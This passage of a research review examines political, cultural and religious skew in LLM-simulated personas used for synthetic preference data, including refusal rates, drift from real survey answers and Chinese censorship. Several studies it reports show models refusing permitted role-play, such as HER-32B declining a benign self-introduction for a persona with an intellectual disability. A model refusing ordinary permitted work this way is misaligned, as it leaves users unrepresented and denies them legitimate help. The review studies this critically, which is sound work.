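DeepSeek V4 Flash, which was tested in both studies, refused under 1% of POLI-SHIFT's multiple-choice prompts but 76% of the audit's abortion questions. Part of the difference is due to the topic, but the audit also let the model answer at length and counted a balanced summary as a refusal. A low refusal rate on multiple-choice questions is therefore weak evidence of a low rate in free-text data.

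Some models are also erratic. *Measuring Opinion Bias* is one of the few studies that test a model on the same topics with several kinds of user.

*Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) covered 38 topics with three user personas each. Llama 4 Maverick refused to answer in 34 of the 114 conversations in which the user asked for its opinion directly. In 25 of those 34, it answered at least one of the other two users on the same topic. When users argued a position instead of asking for the model's opinion, every model's refusal rate fell to 1% or less.

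### Requests that take a side

The studies above put the same question to every user, but a model generating preference data more often receives a request that already takes a political side, such as an instruction to argue for gun control. *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (Li, Chen and Saphra, 2024) varied both the political side of the request and the politics of the user. It tested GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old, so its results are mainly of historical interest.

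Each conversation opened with a user self-introduction written by GPT-3.5, followed by a liberal or conservative request on one of 15 divisive issues. GPT-4o judged whether GPT-3.5's response was a refusal, including polite changes of subject. GPT-3.5 refused conservative requests 44% of the time for conservative users and 76% for liberal users. It refused liberal requests 68% of the time for conservative users and 40% for liberal users.

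The model mostly adapted to the user's politics, refusing both conservatives and liberals more often when they asked for the other side's arguments. Averaged over requests for their own side's arguments and the other side's, it refused conservatives 56% of the time and liberals 58%. Simulations normally ask for views the character holds, so the closest comparison is requests for the user's own side's arguments, which the model refused 44% of the time for conservatives and 40% for liberals. Even that 4-point difference is hard to interpret, because nobody matched the left-wing and right-wing requests for how extreme they were. The overall refusal rates were high partly because Li and colleagues kept only requests that GPT-3.5 had refused for some trial personas and answered for others.

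When users never mentioned politics, GPT-3.5 still treated Black, female and younger users more like declared liberals, and fans of American football teams with conservative fan bases more like declared conservatives (the correlation was 0.42). A political difference in refusals may therefore remain even when a persona leaves out ideology.

### Refusals in role-play

Fu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence. They had five models comment on short news items while playing three characters from a Pew Research Center typology of American voters: one left-wing, one centrist, and one strongly conservative and religious. Four of the models refused less than 0.5% of the time. The fifth, Mistral Small 3.2, never refused in role-play when the prompt contained no information about the user, but refused 4.1% to 4.9% of the time when the prompt also described the user's political identity. Without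 a character to play, it almost never refused those same users.

Fu and colleagues do not break these rates down by character, but the totals limit how large a gap could be. If every refusal went to one of the three characters, that character's rate would be at most 1.5% in four of the models and about 15% in Mistral Small. However, the news items covered the economy, welfare, energy, technology and diplomacy, and none of these areas is devoted to abortion, the topic that most POLI-SHIFT models with notable refusals refused most often. The characters are also mainstream voter types, so the results offer little evidence about how often models would refuse a police abolitionist or someone who wants almost no immigration.

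A model can also comply without supplying the requested opinion, and a refusal count would record that as a success. Fu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to write left-leaning and right-leaning statements for their simulated users. One published example is labelled as a right-leaning statement on family leave from a left-wing persona, but it ends with a call to make paid leave a right.

Two further studies measured refusals in role-play, though neither used political characters. In one of them, *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to answer a questionnaire as a tax accountant who helps clients evade taxes, objecting that it was not that person. It answered all 18 items under the other three identities, and the seven other models accepted the accountant role. The objection was to illegal conduct, but political personas can involve that too, such as an activist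 who sabotages pipelines or a militia member who hides unregistered weapons. Whether such refusals would affect left-wing or right-wing personas more depends on which lawbreaking characters a dataset builder includes.

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) asked OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B to allocate resources between groups, a task from social psychology. In one version, the model refused 23.8% of the time without a persona, 2.5% as an agreeable character and 1.9% as a disagreeable one. For Mistral Small, by contrast, role-play made refusals more common when the prompt also described the user. Refusal rates from tests without role-play therefore can't be assumed to match a generator's rates in character. The study's software initially counted the gpt-oss-120B refusals as formatting errors because it searched for straight apostrophes and the model wrote curly ones.

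Refusal rates have so far depended more on the model and the topic than on the user's political side. For Claude Haiku 5.5, changing the topic from Ukraine to abortion raised the refusal rate by about 70 points, while changing the profile from liberal to conservative raised it by 9. A developer who tests a generator on tax policy therefore learns little about how it will handle abortion. When refusal rates differ between liberal and conservative users, the rate is more often higher for conservatives, but no study here has compared refusals for left-wing and right-wing characters on the topics that models refuse most.

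## When a model does answer in character, whose views does it get wrong?

A model that never refuses can still misrepresent the people it plays. Two studies of older models found larger problems with conservative views than with liberal ones. Newer studies find large errors on both sides. The direction of the error often changes with the question, so one model can portray the same kind of conservative as too mild on one subject and too extreme on another.

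### Older models and unusual opinions

In *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, Liu, Diab and Fried (2024) had seven models write statements as invented Americans. Each persona combined a group, such as political liberals, with an opinion from Pew Research Center surveys, such as support for a path to citizenship for undocumented immigrants. GPT-4 judged whether each statement supported the assigned opinion or the opposite one, and its judgments closely matched those of crowdworkers on a sample of 1,200 statements. A model's steerability is the share of its statements that supported the assigned opinion.

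Six of the models were built on Meta's Llama 2 family, which allowed a comparison of training methods. Average steerability was 81.1% for models that had only learned from example answers, 87.8% for those trained directly on preference pairs and 90.3% for those trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Preference training helped with every kind of opinion, but the reinforcement-learning models improved more on opinions that are more common among liberals than on opinions that are more common among conservatives.

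This difference is between opinions rather than people, so a conservative persona who favours a path to citizenship counts toward the liberal opinions. Steerability also records only which side a statement takes. A persona who wants the border closed would score the same as one who wants slightly stricter enforcement. The result suggests that these models would replace conservative opinions with their opposites more often than they would liberal opinions, but it doesn't measure whether they soften either kind.

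On political topics, all seven models did worse when the opinion was unusual for the group, such as a liberal supporting higher military spending. Average steerability was 92.5% for typical combinations and 75.9% for unusual ones. Across politics, race and gender, the gap averaged 9.7 points. When the models failed, they sometimes wrote the group's stereotypical opinion instead. Such mixed views are common. Liu and colleagues calculate that 44.5% of Americans who call themselves liberal or conservative hold at least one of the ten beliefs most strongly associated with the other side. A generator with this fault would portray many of them as more typical partisans than they are.

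The problem may persist in newer models. In *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) had 18 models predict the policy opinions of real participants in a large American election survey. The models relied heavily on each person's party and were substantially less accurate for less common groups such as Black Republicans. Changing only the order of a person's details in the prompt could shift an estimate of public opinion by ten points or more. A gap of a few points between simulated liberals and conservatives could therefore be due to the prompt's layout.

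*Political Bias in LLMs* (Münker, 2025) compared simulated partisans with real ones using the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which measures how much weight people give to concerns such as fairness, loyalty and respect for authority. Open-weight models, including Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B, filled it in 50 times for each persona. Each persona was a single line telling the model it was "politically and ethically" liberal, moderate or conservative. The real answers came from more than 9,000 people, most of them American, in studies published between 2009 and 2012.

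Münker found a mean squared error (the average squared difference between simulated and real answers) of 0.665 for liberals and 0.972 for conservatives, which is about 46% higher. Squaring removes the sign of each difference, so we can't tell from these figures whether the simulated conservatives were too mild or too extreme. Real liberals and conservatives may also have changed since 2012. In the published example prompt, Münker lists answers from 0 to 5 but then tells the model to reply with a number from 1 to 5, which discourages the strongest disagreement for every persona. Münker attributes the mismatch to the models' alignment training but did not compare models before and after it.

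### Drift in simulated Europeans

Suchecki and Florès collected newer evidence in October 2026 from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini matters directly for synthetic preference data because it is one of the three models used to generate PLURAL. Each persona consisted of a real survey participant's country, nine facts about their life and 21 personal values, all taken from that person's own answers. The models then answered 15 questions that the participant had also answered.

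The table shows the gap between the average simulated and average real answers to nine of these questions, in standard deviations of the real answers. A positive number means the simulated people agreed more than the real ones, or had more of the quality named.

| Question | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Interest in politics | +0.79 | +0.64 |
| Personal responsibility for climate change | +0.66 | +0.54 |
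| Worry about climate change | +0.43 | +0.14 |
| Government should reduce income differences | +0.48 | +0.47 |
| Allow immigrants of a different ethnic group | +0.19 | +0.56 |
| Immigrants make the country better | −0.27 | +0.73 |
| Children should learn obedience | −0.41 | −0.58 |
| The country needs loyalty to its leaders | −0.81 | −0.09 |
| Religiosity | −0.25 | −0.17 |

The two models erred in the same direction on 12 of the 15 questions. Their simulated Europeans cared more about the climate, wanted more redistribution and valued obedience less than the real people they were based on. In most countries, these are shifts to the left. Among the political questions, the models erred in opposite directions only on whether immigrants make the country better, where Gemini's simulated people were more hostile than the real ones and GPT-5-mini's were more approving.

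Some of the drift has little to do with left and right, because the models also overstated people's interest in politics. About 20% of the real participants had no interest in politics at all, compared with 0.1% of the simulated ones. GPT-5-mini made 89% of its characters "quite interested", an answer that a third of the real participants gave. Suchecki and Florès note that the overall pattern is consistent with either a left-leaning tendency or a tendency to give socially desirable answers, and they do not claim to have identified the cause.

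The personas didn't include party or ideology, so the study has no separate results for each political side. If the models shifted everyone toward climate concern, they would still make unworried people too moderate and worried people too extreme. The personas came from real people's answers, so the drift must have arisen when the models answered the questions. When a model writes the personas itself, they can also drift left before it answers any questions.

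### One model, two opposite errors

Besides shifting answers on average, a model may exaggerate or understate the differences between people. Suchecki and Florès used the real survey to estimate the expected answer for a given profile, then measured the slope of the simulated answers against that expectation. A slope of 1 means two profiles differ as much in the simulation as in the survey. A higher slope means the model exaggerates the difference, and a lower slope means the model understates it.

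Combining the shift and the slope gives a rough estimate of where a model will place a given kind of person:

simulated position = average shift + slope × expected real position

Positions are measured in standard deviations from the average real participant. Real people who fit a culturally conservative profile are half a standard deviation more negative than average about immigrants' effect on the country, and half a standard deviation more supportive of loyalty to leaders. The published figures for Gemini 2.5 Flash follow.

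- **Immigrants' effect on the country:** the slope is 1.52 and the average shift is 0.27 in the negative direction. The simulated person is 0.27 + 1.52 × 0.5 = 1.03 standard deviations more negative than average, about twice as far as the real people.
- **Loyalty to leaders:** the slope is 1.15 and the average shift is 0.81 against loyalty. The simulated person is −0.81 + 1.15 × 0.5 = −0.24, which is less supportive of loyalty than the average real participant.

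So the same model exaggerates this person's views on immigration and understates their views on loyalty so much that they end up on the other side of the average. The estimate assumes a linear relationship, and loyalty to leaders is not a conservative cause in all 28 countries. Still, the two errors are large and opposite, so averaging them would make the simulated conservative look fairly accurate.

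A model can have a steep slope without caricaturing conservatives. GPT-5-mini's slope on obedience is 1.28, so it exaggerates the difference between traditional and untraditional profiles. But its average answer also shifted 0.58 standard deviations against obedience, so a profile whose real holders are half a standard deviation above average in support for obedience ends up only 0.06 above average. The model therefore exaggerates the views of people who reject obedience and makes most of those who value it seem milder than they are.

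### Equal errors in different directions

In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) told GPT-4o to answer six questions about environmentally friendly consumption as a typical Democrat or Republican. They scored its answers from 1 to 5 and compared them with those of 248 real Democrats and 252 real Republicans.

The simulated Republican was 0.61 standard deviations less green than real Republicans, and the simulated Democrat was 0.56 standard deviations greener than real Democrats. The errors are almost equal in size, and both exaggerate the party's real position. The first two rows of the table give the averages on the original scale. The third row shows an invented model whose errors are the same size but make both parties too green.

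| Source of answers | Republicans | Democrats | Gap between parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real partisans | 3.73 | 4.15 | 0.4 |
| GPT-4o | 3.08 | 4.58 | 1.5 |
| Invented model | 4.37 | 4.58 | 0.2 |

GPT-4o and the invented model would have the same mean squared error, but a reward model would learn very different things from their data. GPT-4o more than triples the disagreement between the parties. The invented model nearly removes it by making Republicans answer like Democrats, which is the pattern that would count as asymmetric sanitization.

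The real participants also guessed the other party's views. Democrats underestimated Republicans' support for green products by 1.49 standard deviations, a much larger error than GPT-4o made when playing a Republican. Republicans' guesses about Democrats were off by only 0.24 standard deviations, a smaller error than GPT-4o's. People from outside a group may therefore be poor judges of a simulation of it, which adds to the doubts about PERSONA's validation study.

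Models may also caricature right-leaning users more than left-leaning ones. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* cites recent evidence of this. In its own simulations of a social network, Republican agents were more reluctant than Democratic agents to follow opponents, even after the researchers removed party and voting history from the personas. The difference grew as they removed more of the profile. If the same pattern holds for preference data, the generator could represent conservatives less accurately than liberals by making them too partisan, even if it doesn't soften their views at all.

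### Moral positions and factual claims

Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, tested whether a persona changes what a model treats as true or acceptable. They told Llama 3.1 8B to answer as "an American liberal Democrat" or "an American conservative Republican". The test used 360 factual claims on subjects such as election integrity and climate change, and 300 actions related to issues such as abortion and gun ownership. The items came in pairs, with one item for each political side.

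Without a persona, the model tended to endorse the liberal positions and challenge the conservative ones. The conservative persona changed many of its answers, but the model still rarely took certain conservative positions, such as denying that climate change is real. The liberal persona had less to change because the model's default answers were already close to that persona's views.

The researchers also used three kinds of probe, which are simple classifiers that estimate from the model's internal activity whether it represents a statement as true or an action as acceptable. For the conservative actions, the median probability of "acceptable" was between 3% and 21% under the liberal persona and between 67% and 97% under the conservative one, depending on the probe. The conservative persona also raised the probes' estimates that conservative factual claims were true, but they still classified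 many of these claims as untrue. In this model, a one-line persona was enough for the model to adopt conservative moral views, but it only partly changed what the model treated as fact.

The study had no human comparison group, and GPT-5-mini decided which statements each side would endorse, so it is uncertain whether the conservative persona made fewer false claims than real conservatives do. If most real Republicans also reject a claim, the persona portrayed them accurately by rejecting it. When the model's longer answers were scored, a refusal to help with an action also counted as a challenge to it. The same model, Llama 3.1 8B, refused conservative users 13 points more often than liberal ones in POLI-SHIFT, so some of its apparent disagreement with conservative actions may be refusals. Kozlowski and colleagues repeated the probe tests on seven other models, but measured written answers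 only for Llama 3.1 8B.

### When every party fails in the same way

Simulated users often have to react to something, such as an assistant's argument, as well as state an opinion. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026) tested this with records from America in One Room, a 2019 event at which 526 American voters answered a survey, received balanced policy information, discussed it and answered the survey again. Five models, given personas built from each voter's party and 12 other attributes, answered the questions before and after reading the same briefings.

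In one set of questions, real voters and characters played by GPT-5.1 rated their agreement, from 0 to 10, with five statements about people on the other political side, such as that they "are not thinking clearly". Real voters became less hostile after the event, while GPT-5.1's characters became more hostile. These opposite shifts appeared in all three partisan groups, which Wali and Tayyab take as evidence against a one-sided training bias.

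| Group | Change in real voters | Change in GPT-5.1 | Published gap | Recalculated gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | −0.07 | +0.37 | 0.44 | 0.91 |
| Republicans | −0.37 | +0.41 | 0.78 | 1.39 |
| Independents | −0.26 | +0.69 | 0.95 | 1.23 |

The last column recalculates the averages from the results for each question, with the scale reversed for one of the five statements. The other four are hostile, but this one says that the other side has good reasons for its views. The published averages don't reverse it, so they count greater respect as greater hostility. Reversing it roughly doubles the gap for Democrats and makes the gap for Republicans the largest of the three.

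Under both calculations, the error has the same direction for every group but varies in size. This is partly because real Republicans softened more than real Democrats, while GPT-5.1 moved the two parties by similar amounts on the published measure. These results are strong evidence that the model doesn't distort only one side. They are weaker evidence against an asymmetry, because that also depends on how far the model's answers for each side end up from those of real people.

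Before the briefing, GPT-5.1's partisans were milder than real voters on all four hostile statements. For the statement that people on the other side believe things that aren't true, real voters averaged 7.67 and simulated voters 4.47. After the briefing, the simulated average rose to 4.93, still well below the real average of 7.37. But on the statement about not thinking clearly, the simulated voters ended up more hostile than the real ones, averaging 5.71 compared with 4.61. The same characters can therefore look softened or caricatured, depending on the statement and on whether they have just read about politics. The starting positions are averages over all the personas, so they do not show whether one party began further from its real members.

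The other models failed differently. Characters played by Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B became less hostile, as real voters did, but by five to seven times as much. DeepSeek V3's characters hardly changed. Gemini 2.0 Flash overstated the drop for both parties. On the published measure, hostility fell by 1.49 points among its Democratic characters and 1.59 among its Republican ones, compared with 0.07 and 0.37 among real voters. When a separate experiment named the target party in each question, GPT-5.1's partisan characters became slightly more hostile toward the other party but much less critical of their own. Gemini 2.0 Flash's characters showed the reverse pattern.

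The models may differ from real voters partly because the voters also took part in moderated discussions and questioned experts, while the models in the main test only read the briefings. Meeting opponents in person may have reduced the voters' hostility more than the reading did.

Simulated partisans can also be too easy to persuade. *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) matched 176 simulated Republicans, played by OpenAI's o3-mini, one-to-one with real participants. The simulation overestimated how well AI-edited news would work on readers from the other side. All the simulated participants were Republicans, so the experiment cannot show whether simulated Democrats are just as persuadable. Either mistake would distort preference labels. For example, an easily persuaded character will approve of answers that a real person with the same views would reject.

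### How far the findings reach

The most direct evidence of a conservative disadvantage is also the oldest. Liu and colleagues tested Llama 2, its Tulu 2 variants and GPT-3.5, and the newest models in Münker's published results date from 2024. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so neither study supports predictions about a generator someone would choose today.

Two results are well supported for models released in 2025. In a study with 14,000 matched people and very few missing answers, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini shift simulated Europeans toward environmental concern, redistribution and less regard for obedience. This is consistent with a loss of conservative opinion, but there is no breakdown by political side. The other result is that GPT-5.1 gets the direction of opinion change wrong for Democrats, Republicans and independents alike. That result concerns how people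 respond to a briefing about politics, not what they believed beforehand.

None of these studies tests the leading models of late 2026 playing partisan characters. A developer who generates data with one of the newest models has no published estimate of whether it softens conservatives or liberals more. Gemini 2.5 Flash made errors in opposite directions, so testing a model on one or two issues would not provide that estimate.

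## Does the same happen to cultural and religious views outside American party politics?

Models also misrepresent some cultural and religious views, but these errors depend on the subject, the language of the prompt and the developer's country rather than on the American left-right divide. Few studies compare simulated users with real people outside Europe and North America, so most of the evidence concerns models answering as themselves.

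### Views that do not fit a left-right scale

Some cultural and religious views do not divide along American party lines. A devout Catholic may oppose both abortion and cuts to welfare. A father who thinks his daughter's marriage affects the whole family's honour holds a view that neither American party campaigns on. The left and right of one country may agree about a territorial dispute and disagree with people across the border. Members of a linguistic minority who want their own schools may support a party on either side. *A Cross-Cultural Comparison of LLM-based Public Opinion Simulation* (2025) includes a Chinese question on whether traditional Chinese classics should be the basic material for teaching children. Agreement is a traditionalist answer, but it reveals little about a person's views on taxes.

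*When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (2026) compared how strongly 20 models supported joining and leaving various religions. Nearly all of them encouraged people to join the Catholic Church, while nearly all discouraged joining the Jehovah's Witnesses and encouraged leaving. A single average for religious conservatives would hide this difference. The models treated Buddhism evenly on average, but only because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Sonnet 4.6 strongly favoured it while GPT 5.4 and Grok 4.20 strongly disfavoured it.

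A model tuned in one country can also treat a mainstream view from another as harmful. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, 2025) compared five older models with the World Values Survey. In the survey, 91% of New Zealanders and 23% of people in Tajikistan say a man is never justified in beating his wife, while 71% of Dutch people and 19% of Iraqis agree that immigration strengthens cultural diversity. GPT-3.5 gave the majority New Zealand answer on wife-beating and the majority Dutch answer on immigration.

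These two gaps need different treatment. Doubt about immigration is an ordinary political opinion, and a generator that removes it misrepresents most Iraqis. A developer training an assistant has good reason not to reward answers that condone wife-beating, although an accurate simulation of public opinion in Tajikistan would still have to include them.

Zhou and colleagues argue that models with less Western views violate human rights principles more often, but their five models are too few to establish a general trade-off. Language-model judges classified 15.6% of answers from BLOOM, the least Western model, as violations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, compared with 11.9% for GPT-4. But Qwen, also among the least Western, had almost the same rate (14.0%) as GPT-3.5, the most Western (13.9%).

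### German party leaders as characters

In 2024, Batzner and colleagues ran an early test outside the American two-party system. They had ChatGPT-3.5, now obsolete, play the leaders of six German parliamentary groups and respond to 418 policy statements. They compared its answers with the parties' official answers, which are a suitable standard for a party's own leader. The table shows the model's agreement with each party before and after the model took on the role of that party's leader.

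| Leader played | Without a persona | In character | Party the character agreed with most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left (socialist) | 59% | 65% | Greens (67%) |
| Greens | 64% | 70% | Greens (70%) |
| SPD (centre-left) | 62% | 67% | Greens (68%) |
| FDP (economic liberal) | 53% | 61% | FDP (61%) |
| CDU-CSU (conservative) | 55% | 68% | CDU-CSU (68%) |
| AfD (right-wing) | 43% | 56% | CDU-CSU (64%) |

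Every persona moved the model toward the party it represented, but the model kept part of its original left-green alignment. The AfD persona moved it 13 points, twice as far as the Greens persona did, yet still agreed more with the mainstream conservatives than with the AfD. Even 56% overstates the match, because the scoring gives half a point when one side answers "Neutral" and the other takes a position. A model that always answered "Neutral" would therefore score at least 50%. The socialist and centre-left leader personas also ended up slightly closer to the Greens than to their own parties.

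### Simulated people in other countries

Models can estimate a country's opinions well and still portray its people badly. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) had models estimate how adults in a given country and year would rate homosexuality and abortion, from never to always justifiable. The estimates captured differences between countries but did not reliably track change over time. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) found that simulated participants in the European Social Survey answered according to assumptions about their country instead of individual attitudes.

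Together, these findings suggest that people who disagree with their compatriots are most at risk of being misrepresented, such as a religious traditionalist in a secular country or an atheist in a devout one. PLURAL tested whether a classifier could still identify a respondent's country, but this test would not detect the error because national stereotypes make the country easier to identify.

Some results from outside Europe and North America are encouraging. González-Bustamante (2025), in *Emulating Public Opinion*, generated 189,696 synthetic profiles for a Chilean survey and achieved over 90% accuracy on questions about trust. However, accuracy varied considerably between questions, and trust is less divisive than abortion. *Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings* (2025) found a mismatch between simulated and real people in Bangladesh.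 It compared personas with recruits who identified with the same groups, using 100 questions on politics, gender and religion.

Models may also leave religion out. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026) found that models' answers to everyday ethical questions generally lacked religious content. The study tested models without personas, but a similar omission could occur when a model simulates a believer who faces a family quarrel and never thinks of praying or asking a pastor.

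Party associations outside the United States can also differ from the American pattern. Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Western Politics*, had six models choose which of two nearly identical statements about rival parties or leaders was more plausible. The models gave the Democrats 600 positive associations and the Republicans 48. In India, the governing BJP received both the most positive and the most negative associations, so the models had no simple preference for or against it. The format pushed models to pick a side, which probably exaggerates their preferences. The study did not test role-play.

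This evidence is too thin to establish whether religious traditionalists in countries such as Bangladesh lose more in simulation than their secular neighbours do.

### Training a model to respect global-citizenship values

Shen, Logeswaran and colleagues (2026), in *When Personas Become Harmful*, tried to explicitly separate legitimate opinions from harmful ones. They argue that neither position on legal abortion is clearly wrong, and that a model fails its user if it refuses to play a persona or makes a committed conservative support legal abortion. They also want to prevent models from blindly following a persona. In their example, a persona's religious opposition to same-sex marriage is legitimate, but a model playing that persona may go on to demean gay people.

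Shen and colleagues drew the line using nine principles from a 2015 education guide by UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and culture. These include human rights, respect for diversity, inclusive relationships and care for the common good. The team also wrote the instruction that a language model uses to judge each answer. The instruction defines harm as violating global-citizenship values and encouraging "discrimination, hatred, exclusion, dehumanization, or disregard for shared human dignity".

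The researchers then collected about 11,000 topics from a debate website and the news. GPT-4.1 wrote opposing personas for each topic and made them more extreme over several rounds, trying to get a harmful answer from GPT-4o-mini. It succeeded for 47% of the debate topics and 55% of the news topics. Personas built on the value of power led to harmful answers in 72% of cases, those built on tradition in 60%, and those built on universalism (tolerance and protection for all people) in 38%. The personas were deliberately extreme, so these rates do not apply to ordinary traditional people. The rate for universalism is low partly by definition, because that value closely resembles the UNESCO principles.

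A language model rewrote the harmful answers to fit the principles while keeping the persona's values. The team then trained five open-weight models on the results. For Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, average harm fell from 0.616 to 0.245 on a scale from 0 to 1, and faithfulness to the persona fell from 0.842 to 0.635.

A second version of the models has two controls, persona adherence and safety, which the user sets from 1 to 5. Each training example is labeled for how faithful and how safe it is, so the model learns to produce different combinations. With adherence at 5, raising safety from 1 to 5 in Qwen3-14B increased measured safety from 0.36 to 0.80 but reduced measured faithfulness from about 0.96 to 0.68. With adherence at 1 and safety at 5, faithfulness was 0.18 because the model mostly ignored the persona.

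In one published example, the persona is a descendant of German army officers who sees foreign criticism as an attack on national honour, and the question is whether a warship builder should sell shares to the public. With both controls at 3, a middle setting, the character supports the sale but adds that a strong defence industry can be compatible with human rights and international cooperation. Nothing in the persona suggests this belief. The addition makes the answer less aggressive but also sanitizes the character.

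The word "exclusion" in the judge's instruction could apply to many lawful and common positions. Some churches ordain only men, some parents want their children to marry within the faith, and some nationalists want citizenship to depend on descent. Because these positions all exclude somebody, a strict judge could label them harmful, and a rewrite could turn the believer into someone who respects every choice equally. The published faithfulness scores don't show how often this happens, because a lower score may reflect either gentler language or a changed position.

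Shen and colleagues acknowledge that critics may see the principles as liberal-democratic values that not all cultures share. They reply that UNESCO's 194 member states recognise the principles, that these are general commitments rather than verdicts on particular disputes, and that other developers can substitute their own principles. They consider them the only suitable common ground. The principles are a reasonable basis for rejecting dehumanising language, but a weaker one for judging views on marriage or citizenship, because governments that all endorse "respect for diversity" disagree about what it requires, which leaves the decision to the judge model.

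Some details of the method also count against the objection. One training stage teaches the model to prefer the rewritten answer over the answer it gives without a persona, which should discourage bland neutrality. Harm scores fell most for personas built on universalism and benevolence, so by that measure the training changed them more than traditional personas. In a small sample, three human annotators agreed with 93% of the harmful labels.

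### When protecting a group removes its voice

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, found that a rule meant to protect people sometimes prevented a model from representing them. They gave eight models 1,144 detailed personas and prompted them for a self-introduction from each one. HER-32B, a model trained specifically for role-play, sometimes refused when the persona had an intellectual disability, citing policies against dehumanising or stereotyped portrayals of vulnerable groups.

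The concern is legitimate, since a poor imitation of someone with an intellectual disability could be cruel. But the prompt asked only for the person's background, values and outlook, and the model treated the disability itself as the problem. If a pipeline discards such refusals, a personalised assistant trained on its data will learn nothing from that data about what these users want. Xiao and colleagues give examples but no refusal rate, so the problem may be rare. Llama 3.1 8B's high refusal rate for Indigenous users in POLI-SHIFT could have a similar cause, but that study did not test this.

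HER-32B also refused to play an accountant who had no education and was both neurotic and disagreeable, on the grounds that the profile was contradictory. Xiao and colleagues had deliberately kept such unusual combinations. They interpret the refusal, which protected no one, as reflecting a stereotype about who becomes an accountant.

### Restrictions that protect a government

Chinese developers must restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability. They must also register a service with the Cyberspace Administration of China before launching it, and 611 services had been registered by November 2025, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, tested nine models on 145 political questions. CEIAS puts the refusal rates at 30%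 to 60% for the Chinese models and 0% to 3% for the Western ones. The difference was smaller on less sensitive questions.

In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested how the country a request concerns affects whether models refuse it. They wrote requests in which an ordinary citizen asks for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity, then changed only the city names and the word for the government. The table gives the share of English-language requests that four Chinese and four American models refused.

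| Models | China | A foreign democracy | A fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| American | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, outlined how to organise a petition in a Canadian city, but refused the same help for Chinese cities and recommended official channels instead. The requests differed only in location, so general caution about politics cannot explain the gap. The American models were also more cautious about China, but their gap was much smaller.

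The Chinese models refused 23.6% of requests that only expressed a pro-government opinion and 53.7% of those that mobilised people in the government's favour. For requests critical of the government, the rates were 41.7% and 65.7%. The models could usually tell opinion from mobilisation when asked to classify the requests, so confusing the two does not explain why they refused so much ordinary criticism. If these rates carried over to role-play, which the study did not test, a synthetic dataset would keep most government supporters who only voice opinions and lose most organisers on both sides.

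Language changes the form of the restriction. When Liu, Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, the Chinese models deflected 23% of political requests without openly refusing, compared with 2% in English. They typically pointed the user to official channels or gave heavily qualified help. Language also affects Western models. *State media control influences large language models* (2026) found that commercial models described China's institutions and leaders more favourably in Chinese than in English, and Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, names GPT-4o and Claude Opus among those models.

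Russian models show a similar pattern. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), GigaChat and YandexGPT refused very often when asked in Russian about political figures. Some of those refusals may be harmless, because the study sometimes counted it as a refusal when a model said it did not recognise a person.

A locally built generator does not necessarily reflect local values. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) tested Chinese models on moral questionnaires and found that they still expressed American values. A developer who switches to a Chinese model to represent Chinese users could therefore end up with American views on divorce and euthanasia, along with Chinese limits on political speech.

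## Do richer backstories reduce the skew or add to it?

Richer backstories can reduce the skew or add to it, depending more on the source of the added detail than on the amount. When chat models invented the details of American voters' lives, simulated elections moved left as the profiles grew, until every state voted Democratic. When base models wrote long life stories and then answered surveys in character, longer stories brought the answers closer to those of real partisans, although the improvement was smaller for Republicans than for Democrats.

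### Why detail could help or hurt

A short persona leaves most of a person's politics open. "A 58-year-old white woman from Ohio" could describe someone who wants immigration almost stopped or someone who wants to abolish the police, so the model has to fill in the rest with a stereotype or its own default lean. A more detailed profile, such as one saying she stopped voting for Democrats when her factory closed, should leave the model much less to fill in.

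The prediction reverses if the generator invents the detail. It might give the woman a community garden and a book club instead of a closed factory. Either life is plausible, but a slight tendency in each choice adds up over many choices. Suppose the woman starts with a 50% chance of voting Democratic and each invented detail multiplies the odds by 1.2. One detail raises the chance to 55%, and ten raise it to 86%. Details from a real woman's life would also add up, but they would move the profile toward her own politics.

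Requesting one trait can also change others. *The Personality Trap* (2026) found that when researchers asked for highly neurotic people, models wrote more women, especially Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B. Human studies report a similar link, but a developer who specified only a personality score would still get a different gender mix. Overall, the populations the models wrote were skewed toward Western, educated and wealthy societies.

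### When chat models invent the details

The largest test comes from Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*. They produced about a million personas with six open-weight models, including Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, at four levels of generated detail:

- **Census profile:** age, sex, race and state, drawn from census data without a language model.
- **Objective profile:** the model adds facts such as income, education and occupation, mostly from fixed lists.
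- **Subjective profile:** the model also adds personality, lifestyle, religion, ideology and party, much as GPT-4 did in PERSONA.
- **Narrative:** the model turns the census profile into a free-form description of a person.

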